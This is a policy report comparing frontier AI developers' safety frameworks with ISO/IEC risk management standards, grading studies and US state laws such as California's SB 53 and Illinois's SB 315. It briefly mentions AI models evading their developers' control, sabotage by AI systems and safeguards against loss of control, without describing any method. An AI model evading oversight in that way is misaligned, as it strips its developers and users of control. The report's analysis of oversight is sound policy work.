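None of these definitions refers to an ISO, IEC or NIST document. OpenAI comes closest to using an outside scale. Its higher threshold, Critical, includes helping an expert develop a new threat comparable to a "CDC Class A biological agent", a reference to the US public health agency's list of the most dangerous germs and toxins. That list ranks agents by the harm they could do, so it does not help a tester decide whether a model has enabled an expert to create such a threat.

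Because of these differences, the same model could reach one company's threshold but not another's. Suppose a new model gives a biology student much more help than a search engine did in 2021, but no more than rival models already give. It could reach OpenAI's High threshold, because OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. Meta would have to ask whether the model "uniquely" enables the attack, and might conclude that it does not.

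Standards are lacking here partly because the science is young. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a rule that its tests should leave a sixfold safety buffer, measured in computing power, before a threshold. It said it could not predict precisely how large the buffer should be. If a standards committee had made the sixfold figure a requirement, it would have had to amend the standard within about a year.

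Standards could still help with the tests that come before the decision. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A standard could define how to run the tests, how many questions to use and how to report uncertainty, much as NIST's drafts on benchmarks are meant to do. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. A better testing standard would improve the evidence for that decision, but it would not settle how much danger the company should accept.

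Companies have often borrowed from one another in writing these parts of their frameworks. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework for its five criteria for deciding which abilities to track, and based its reports on capabilities and safeguards on Anthropic's. Borrowing is faster than writing a standard, but it has no public comment stage and gives outsiders no right to object.

### Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

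Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to do so. The auditing firm Schellman Compliance issued the certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited Schellman but does not audit Anthropic.

A company seeking certification first sets the scope, based on its business and what customers and regulators expect. The auditor checks that the scope makes sense. For example, a developer could include the service it sells to businesses but leave out experimental models that only its researchers use. Anthropic's announcement does not describe the scope and directs readers to the certificate on the company's website.

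Management system audits normally have two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the policies, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability to see whether the company is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and examines a sample of records to see whether the company follows its written policies and procedures. If a procedure requires an impact assessment before each release, the auditor might ask for the assessments for several releases. The company must correct any serious failure before it receives the certificate. Certificates usually last three years, with at least one shorter audit each year.

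Such an audit can uncover real problems. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy, a lapse that an auditor could find by comparing dates. But Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed and poorer tests. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no interval for testing dangerous abilities, so an auditor could not cite it to insist on three months.

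In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check that the company assigned someone to make this judgement and kept a record of it. The auditor does not repeat the tests or decide whether the judgement was right, and the standard sets no level of research ability at which a developer must withhold a model.

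A certificate also cannot cover the details of models built after the audit. Anthropic can release a new model between audits without the auditor's approval, provided it follows its own procedures. Anthropic wrote that the certificate gave "independent validation" of a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. That is a fair description if "framework" means the company's processes, but a customer could easily read it as a statement about the models' safety.

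Anthropic's policy provides for two other outside checks. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. Like certification, this review does not assess results. In the second check, outside experts read Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models and publish their view of the reasoning and the level of risk. Anthropic must obtain this expert review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one.

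The expert review bears much more directly on whether a model is safe than a certificate does, but it is less established. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews and calls the practice an experiment. No board accredits the reviewers, so Anthropic has written its own rules on their expertise and conflicts of interest, and selects them with the trust's approval.

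### How company practice becomes shared guidance

Companies also influence the documents that others may later use as standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published an issue brief on the components of a safety framework. The brief gives members and other companies a common outline based on what members already do. OpenAI also takes feedback from the Forum when deciding which risks to track.

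METR does similar work from outside the industry. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by December 2025 the comparison had grown to 12. METR has also written model texts that a company could adapt. One, a Safety and Security Framework revised in November (METR, 2025), has chapters on safeguards, evaluation quality, monitoring after release, model reports and the division of responsibility. It calls for qualified, adequately resourced evaluation teams and independent external evaluators.

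But these texts are not draft standards. METR says its examples are illustrative and not recommendations. For one of these texts to become an international standard, it would have to go through the full ISO/IEC process, starting with a proposal. NIST's zero drafts offer another possible route.

When the Seoul commitments appeared, GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards for responsible AI development. Companies have since adopted similar terms and procedures, but SC 42's main published standards still contain little about dangerous abilities. Legislators seem to have moved faster than SC 42, since GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

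A standard that only recorded common practice could also be weak. METR found only three of its nine elements in all 12 frameworks: safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. A standard limited to those three would leave out capability thresholds, which nine frameworks had, conditions for halting development, which eight had, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which seven had.

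## How company frameworks compare with risk management standards

METR compared company frameworks with one another, which cannot reveal what all of them lack. Other researchers have compared the frameworks with risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues (2025) compared five frameworks with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. They described the differences without grading the frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria.

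The two studies are not fully independent. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, co-wrote both. The 65 criteria come from a model framework that he and colleagues proposed in 2025. Both studies assessed the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic's major revision of February 2026.

### The five frameworks stage by stage

Risk management starts with a system of responsibilities. Ziosi and colleagues found signs of ISO 31000's division between management and oversight at OpenAI, where a board committee has an oversight role. Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to one officer, Microsoft to its executive officers and Google to a council. Most of the frameworks are vague about whether the people responsible will have enough money and staff, or don't address it.

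An organisation then sets its risk criteria. Under ISO/IEC 23894, it considers how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, and how to account for risks that occur together. The five companies mostly use capability thresholds and seldom explain why they chose them. These thresholds describe what a model can do, but risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. It is therefore unclear whether two thresholds with the same number or label, one for biological weapons and one for automated research, represent the same level of risk. American aviation rules are much more explicit, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

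The standards describe a procedure for identifying risks that takes into account the limits of what the organisation knows. The companies mostly begin with a fixed list, such as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI and Meta do give criteria for adding a risk, which must be plausible, extremely serious, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI also requires it to be measurable, so a grave danger that nobody can yet measure could stay off the list. Several companies mention red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave dangerously. But they also use it to test safeguards, and they rarely explain how it would reveal a new kind of risk.

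In the analysis stage, the companies rely heavily on tests of their models, while the standards recommend several complementary methods for very uncertain events. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks rarely explain how a test result leads to an estimate of likelihood and severity. Meta and Anthropic also compare a new model with other models to decide how much testing it needs. ISO 14971 lets a device maker reuse the analysis of a similar device only after systematically studying how the differences could create hazards. It is unclear whether AI developers do anything comparable.

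The companies are often more definite than the standards about risk evaluation. Meta, for example, links its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Guide 51 calls for two evaluations, one before safeguards and one after, so that choosing safeguards and approving a release are separate decisions. Microsoft follows this pattern, but it is less common among the other companies.

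For the last stage, treatment, the companies list many safeguards that are rare in ISO/IEC 23894, including misuse filters and staged release. They seldom justify their choice of safeguards or explain how they will implement them. OpenAI, however, describes how it selects safeguards and decides whether they are sufficient.

### Grades for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues divided their criteria into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total score: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each area, they weighted the criteria by their own judgement of importance. A framework could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A bare mention earned 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps earned 50%. Statements worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers split the initial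 scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

OpenAI, for example, scored 32% for risk identification. This is a weighted average of its scores for covering known risks (63%, with a weight of 40%), looking for unknown ones (0%, with a weight of 20%) and modelling how risks lead to harm (18%, with a weight of 40%).

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
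|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
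| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the last row from the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five that the researchers considered the leading developers. G42, an Emirati company, scored highest on external audit because it promises one every year.

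There are reasons to be cautious about that 51%. Practices that suit one company may not suit another, and a company with less capable models can easily make ambitious promises because it may never have to carry them out. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

Governance has the largest gap between the median and the best available practice. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, so AI companies have examples to copy. Yet only Anthropic documented a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

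Risk analysis and evaluation has the lowest ceiling, at 28%. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, and none set a measurable minimum for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of dangerous requests. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may fall short on governance because they haven't adopted known practices, while better risk analysis may require methods that nobody has developed. The scores fit that explanation, since copying peers helps little with risk analysis.

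Scores for safeguards show a similar contrast. The best score was 74% for security measures, 40% for measures to prevent misuse of a released model, and 30% for measures against losing control of a model, where the median was 6%. Amazon scored the 74% with nearly three pages of detail, which name the AES-256 encryption standard and FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption products. Long-established standards seem to help companies make precise commitments, though Amazon also has a large cloud business and would know this subject well anyway.

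No company scored above 10% for seeking out unknown risks. OpenAI's first framework had provided for a team to identify new categories of risk, but the version that Stelling and colleagues graded did not.

### A biological threshold in the ISO process

Suppose a company sets a threshold at "meaningful help to a novice in making a known biological threat". The wording resembles several real thresholds, but the company and its figures are invented.

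The company would first describe the context, including who can use the model and through which products. The threshold is the same whether the company monitors every user or lets anyone download the model, even though the risk is very different.

The company would next need to define its criteria. A "novice" could be a biology graduate or someone with no scientific training, and known biological threats vary greatly in how many people they could kill. The company would also need to state how much risk it accepts. For comparison, Ziosi and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on open problems, cite limits from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

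A "meaningful" increase also has to be measured against a baseline. Suppose the company counts a rise of five percentage points in novices' success rate as meaningful, and compares each new model with the best one already available. Five successive models could each raise the rate by three points without reaching the threshold, even though together they would raise it by 15. The 2026 paper warns that such shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk.

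When identifying risks, the company would consider not only the model's abilities but also who might attempt an attack, what stops them now, and whether they could steal the model or get around its safeguards.

For the analysis, the company runs a trial in which 50 novices have the model and another 50 have only an internet connection. All of them attempt a harmless planning exercise. Ten people with the model succeed, compared with five without it, a difference of ten percentage points. With groups this small, a simple calculation shows that the true difference could be anywhere from about minus 4 to plus 24 points.

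Even if the ten-point difference were exactly right, it would only describe the results of an exercise. The company has to make several more assumptions to estimate likelihood and severity.

| Estimate | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by novices using the model each year | 1 | 10 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 10% | 50% |
| Added chance of completing a plan, from the trial | 10 points | 10 points |
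| Chance of carrying out a completed plan | 1% | 10% |
| Added attacks per year | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Average deaths per attack | 10 | 10,000 |
| Average added deaths per year | 0.001 | 500 |

The company multiplies the first four rows to get the number of added attacks per year. The same trial result could mean one more attack every 10,000 years or one every 20 years, and the estimates of deaths differ by a factor of 500,000. The threshold includes none of the assumptions behind these differences. Ziosi and colleagues point out more generally in the 2026 paper that capability tests alone cannot measure risk.

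At the evaluation stage, a company that uses only the threshold asks whether ten points is "meaningful". A company following the ISO process compares the estimated risk with the limit it set earlier. If the limit were one added death a year, only the low case would be acceptable. With estimates so far apart, the company would need to investigate further before deciding.

Finally, the company improves its safeguards so that only 1% of attempts get past them. In the high case, the average falls from 500 deaths a year to ten, which is still ten times the limit. A company with only a capability threshold would know it had added a safeguard, but not whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

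### Where the companies are ahead

A company that followed ISO 31000 alone would miss several useful practices, including incident reporting and outside testing, both of which Ziosi and colleagues consider important for frontier AI. Microsoft's channels for reporting breaches of its framework also cover serious incidents, and Anthropic provided for incident reporting in its security rules. OpenAI provided for outsiders to test its models and safeguards.

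Because testing time is limited, Anthropic and Microsoft start with a quick check for signs of dangerous ability and run a full assessment if they find any. Guide 51 describes risk analysis in detail but has no such early check. Google tests a model together with extra software and tools, because users will probably combine them and a model tested alone might appear less capable than it is.

Another strength is the frameworks' rules on whether to proceed with developing or releasing a model. Stelling and colleagues scored nine of the twelve frameworks at least 50% on these rules.

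However, outside testing is often not fully independent. Studies cited in the 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues found that a developer often chooses and pays the assessor, sets the scope and may be able to block publication of bad results. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside findings. The standards mention independent review but don't explain how to secure it.

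### What a low score means

The grades measure published promises, so a company with careful staff and a brief policy can score lower than a careless one with a detailed policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also say they did not judge the quality of the promises. A company could therefore set a clear threshold far too high and still receive a good mark for having one.

Other ratings confirm that the choice of evidence affects companies' scores. AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses developers' safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta 21%, partly because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release.

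Companies do not always do what they promise in writing. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had promised to share evaluation results.

The low scores are therefore evidence that outsiders can hold the companies to few commitments, but poor evidence that one company's models are more dangerous than another's. If a company says it "may" pause development, nobody can show that it broke its word by continuing. A company may have good reasons for such flexibility while methods are still changing. Stelling and colleagues also accept that the frameworks may work reasonably well as tools for internal learning.

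Revisions pose the same problem. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024, but the next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates". The companies may have found the old wording unworkable, or they may have wanted more freedom. Outsiders cannot tell which without published reasons. In 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally and published its reasons, so readers could at least judge the argument.

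### Whether established risk management suits frontier AI

One objection to these comparisons is that older industries had advantages AI developers lack. Aviation and nuclear power improved their methods over decades, partly by studying accidents. AI developers have few past disasters to study, and Stelling and colleagues note that some possible harms could be irreversible or global. They conclude that developers need to prepare earlier than those industries did. But the lack of accidents also makes it harder to estimate how likely such harms are.

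Some established techniques also depend on engineers understanding the system's design. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team goes through a chemical plant and asks what would happen if a flow were too high, too low or absent. A general-purpose model has no comparable plan of how it should behave in every use. In their 2026 paper, Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for bounded, predictable systems may not work well for models whose parts and users interact in complex ways. Tracing a possible harm back to its causes can still help, but this works poorly for causes such as competition between developers.

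The paper sorts the unsolved problems into three types, which call for different remedies. In one type, scientists have not reached consensus, for example on how to design tests that remain valid as models improve. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a result, and testers may give a model less computing time or weaker tools than later users will. Trials with people are more realistic but slow and expensive, and in sensitive fields they may create security risks. Safeguards raise a similar difficulty because most are too new to have a long record of use.

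Other problems arise because frontier practice conflicts with established risk management. One example, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that developers set thresholds for a model's capabilities instead of limits on harm. Capability thresholds are especially unsuitable for harms to fundamental rights, which capability tests may not reveal. A standards committee cannot simply add the usual requirement to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, because developers do not yet have an agreed way to do so.

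The third type is failure to apply what people already know. The paper's examples are a lack of genuinely independent assessors and companies using different baselines. Standards could help most with this type, since a committee could require every developer to state its baseline.

Researchers are developing ways to link test results to estimates of harm. One approach divides an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each without AI, and uses test scores to estimate how much a model changes those chances. A team has applied it to nine types of cyberattack. Where data are missing, researchers can ask experts for estimates, but it is unclear how much to rely on these for frontier AI. Readers could also take a single figure to be more certain than it is, for example if the company in the biological example published the figure of 500 deaths without the low case.

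That danger is a good reason to publish ranges and assumptions rather than omit them. In the example, the company could not say how many people its model might kill, but it could say which attackers it had in mind, which baseline it used and which estimate mattered most, and so know where to direct its research. Companies already publish some of this information. Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios, and xAI's sets out five steps through which someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon.

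## American state laws that make companies answer to standards

Before 2026, American AI companies could choose whether to publish a safety framework and whether to mention standards in it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain how they approach technical standards.

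SB 53 is a much narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lawmakers weakened the new bill before passing it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

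### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The others include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of model weights.

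A developer therefore has to describe its approach to standards, but it does not have to adopt any. The Act names no standard and sets no level of acceptable risk. It leaves "industry-consensus best practices" undefined, so a developer could cite a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers founded. According to the committee analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could probably comply by writing that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001, found it unsuitable and used its own methods.

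Some summaries make the duty sound stricter than the Act's wording does. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) wrote that a company must describe how it "has incorporated" standards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes further, saying that frameworks "must show alignment" with them.

The clause applies only to "large frontier developers". A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards this total, so a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train at first and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine would exceed the threshold. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. One with less revenue must publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents, but it does not need a framework.

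The framework also has to cover only catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
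- by evading the control of its developer or user

A company can therefore leave its approach to fair-hiring standards out of the document, even though fairness is one of the objectives in ISO/IEC 23894.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as "large", and a much smaller share for the leading ones. A developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance, or breaking its own framework.

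A cited standard gains legal force because a developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, explain that the commitments in a framework are legally binding. If a developer writes that it maintains ISO/IEC 27001 certification for its security programme and then lets the certificate lapse, the Attorney General could sue, even though SB 53 does not require the certificate. If the developer had written only that ISO/IEC 27001 "informs" its security, the Attorney General would have almost no basis for proving a breach, which gives lawyers a good reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

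A developer can also withdraw a commitment. It must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule addresses the unexplained revisions that researchers found at xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, but the Act sets no test for whether a justification is good enough.

SB 53 gives outside documents more force for incident reporting. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, and a developer may then declare that it will follow that document instead. Meeting the document's terms counts as compliance, and failing to meet them violates the Act. Non-binding federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company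 that chose to follow it. This is SB 53's closest equivalent to the EU's presumption of conformity, although it covers only incident reporting.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the company was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with California's AI safety law. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It describes tiers for judging a model's abilities, the safeguards for each risk, and how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. In its announcement, Anthropic said much of this had evolved from practices it had followed since 2023, and it did not mention any ISO, IEC or NIST document.

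OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under California law and as the public summary of a document that the EU's code of practice requires. OpenAI deals with AI risk management standards in two sentences of the introduction. It writes that its approach is "informed by" emerging standards, including ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and by frontier safety laws, and that it draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies and on industry best practices. Those two sentences cover all three items in the Californian clause. Neither ISO 42001 nor the NIST framework appears again, so a reader cannot tell which parts OpenAI used or what it changed as a result.

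OpenAI is more specific about security.

| OpenAI's wording | Standard or scheme | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| "informed by" | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Almost nothing |
| "aligned with" | ISO/IEC 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 | Whether the security and privacy programme resembles them |
| "audits" | SOC 2 Type II | Whether an accountant has issued a recent report, and what it covers |
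| "certification" | ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether a valid certificate exists, and what it covers |

ISO/IEC 27017 covers security in cloud services, 27018 covers personal data in them, and 27701 covers privacy management. A SOC 2 Type II report covers how well controls worked over a period, usually several months, rather than on one day. The firmest references are to information security standards, as in the voluntary frameworks.

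The rest of OpenAI's document uses the vocabulary of risk management standards. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, then considers the residual risk, and does not deploy a model if that risk exceeds acceptable levels. This is closer to ISO/IEC Guide 51 than a capability threshold alone would be. But OpenAI does not state what level is acceptable, and its risk tiers still describe what a model can do. For example, the second biological tier closely follows the High threshold in its voluntary policy. The document gives a figure for severity, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but this matches the figure in the Californian statute and does not come from a standard.

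### Why the voluntary policies remain

Both companies kept their older policies alongside the new documents. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practices should be, even where they go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for keeping its Preparedness Framework. It also notes that its voluntary policy can use a different definition of catastrophic risk and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. A model too small for the statute can therefore still fall under the company's own rules.

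Liability may be another reason for the separation, though neither company mentions it. A company can be penalized for breaking a promise in its statutory framework, and the same promise is harder to enforce in a separate policy. But SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them, including in a separate policy, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI also links its two documents, writing that they "together describe" its practices and referring readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it decides on releases.

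Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning transparency commitments "quietly", and the law can do little more than that. Two months later, Anthropic gave up its voluntary promise to pause development unilaterally. If the promise had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would still have allowed the change, provided Anthropic published its reasons within 30 days.

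### New York, Illinois and California's audit laws

Other states have copied much of SB 53, and two further Californian laws deal with the people who check AI companies.

| Law | When it applies | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Since 1 January 2026 | Published framework with an account of the approach to standards |
| RAISE Act, New York | From 1 January 2027 | More detailed frameworks and faster incident reports |
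| SB 315, Illinois | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit |
| SB 813, California | From 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | State designation of expert verifiers |
| AB 1405, California | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Compulsory registration of AI auditors |

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 went further than SB 53. It required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). New York later amended the act, and Kodama and Chen (January 2026) describe it as quite similar to SB 53 apart from the quicker reports and more detailed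 frameworks.

Illinois made the largest addition by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026 and draws heavily on the Californian and New York acts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. The audit requirement applies from the same date, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. Penalties reach $1 million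 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

In September 2026 California passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires anyone to be audited. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

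Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California from 2029 must register with the same agency, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid interests that could impair their objectivity and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct through the registry.

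### What an auditor will audit against

An auditor compares what a company did with written criteria. Financial auditors use accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for catastrophic AI risk.

An audit could check a company against its own framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocols, delayed until 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow. The Illinois audit seems similar, since Latham & Watkins calls it a "compliance audit" and Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as an audit of the developer's compliance.

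OpenAI's document suggests how such an audit might go. OpenAI promises to publish material changes within 30 days, which the auditor can check by comparing two dates. It promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, and the auditor can ask for the record. The auditor can also ask to see the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. But OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels is much harder to audit, because the document sets no level. OpenAI also promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The auditor can confirm that this justification exists and that the right people saw it, but has no criterion for deciding whether it is correct.

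Audits of this kind are worth having because they can catch false claims and neglected procedures, but they also favour companies that promise little. If a developer commits to testing every three months and finishes three days late, as Anthropic did in 2024, its auditor has something to report, which would not be the case if the developer had committed only to testing "as appropriate".

The auditor could instead use published standards. This would work fairly well for security, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limits on dangerous abilities for the auditor to check.

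Under SB 813, the criteria come partly from the auditors. An organisation that applies for designation must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies, and it must convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for companies that wanted to exceed them. The final law does not create this commission.

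The standards identified under SB 813 may still matter in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of these standards is relevant evidence but not conclusive. A developer could show the audit to a jury as a sign of care, and the injured person could argue that the standard was too weak. Failure to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. The audit gives a developer much less protection than an EU company gets from a cited harmonised standard, which seems appropriate while the standards do not yet exist.

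When auditors propose their own methods, developers may choose the auditor who asks least of them. Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" in a set of proposals for new legislation. SB 813 allows the assessed company to pay its auditor, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also wants evaluators to give their own view of how dangerous a developer's models are, which goes well beyond checking compliance. It concedes that a mature community of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

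Illinois will require its first audits from January 2028. California's criteria for verifiers are due the same month, and its registry of auditors does not have to open until a year later. The first auditors will probably have to settle many questions of method themselves, and their answers could become common practice before a standards committee has voted on any standard.

### Should the law name a standard?

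Critics of SB 53 object that a company can cite standards without changing what it does. OpenAI's two sentences show how little text the clause requires, though the company may have done more than they describe. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and require companies to follow the resulting standards. Those standards could include minimum safety measures based on what companies already promise.

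Supporters of the lighter approach reply that fixed rules would soon be wrong. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued against locking in technical approaches that "may not make sense over time" and asked for requirements that could adapt as good practice emerged. The sixfold safety buffer that Anthropic dropped in 2024 supports this argument. If a statute had required the buffer, every developer would have had to keep following it until the legislature acted.

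This defence is persuasive for capability thresholds and safety margins, where the science is unsettled, but weaker as an argument against fuller disclosure. A state could leave the choice of standards open and still make each developer list the ones it uses, say which parts it follows, and explain why it leaves out the rest. Companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already write something similar in their statements of applicability. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals go partway towards this, since they would have each framework describe "the standards relied on" in evaluating each of the main risks.

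### Federal preemption and the White House accord

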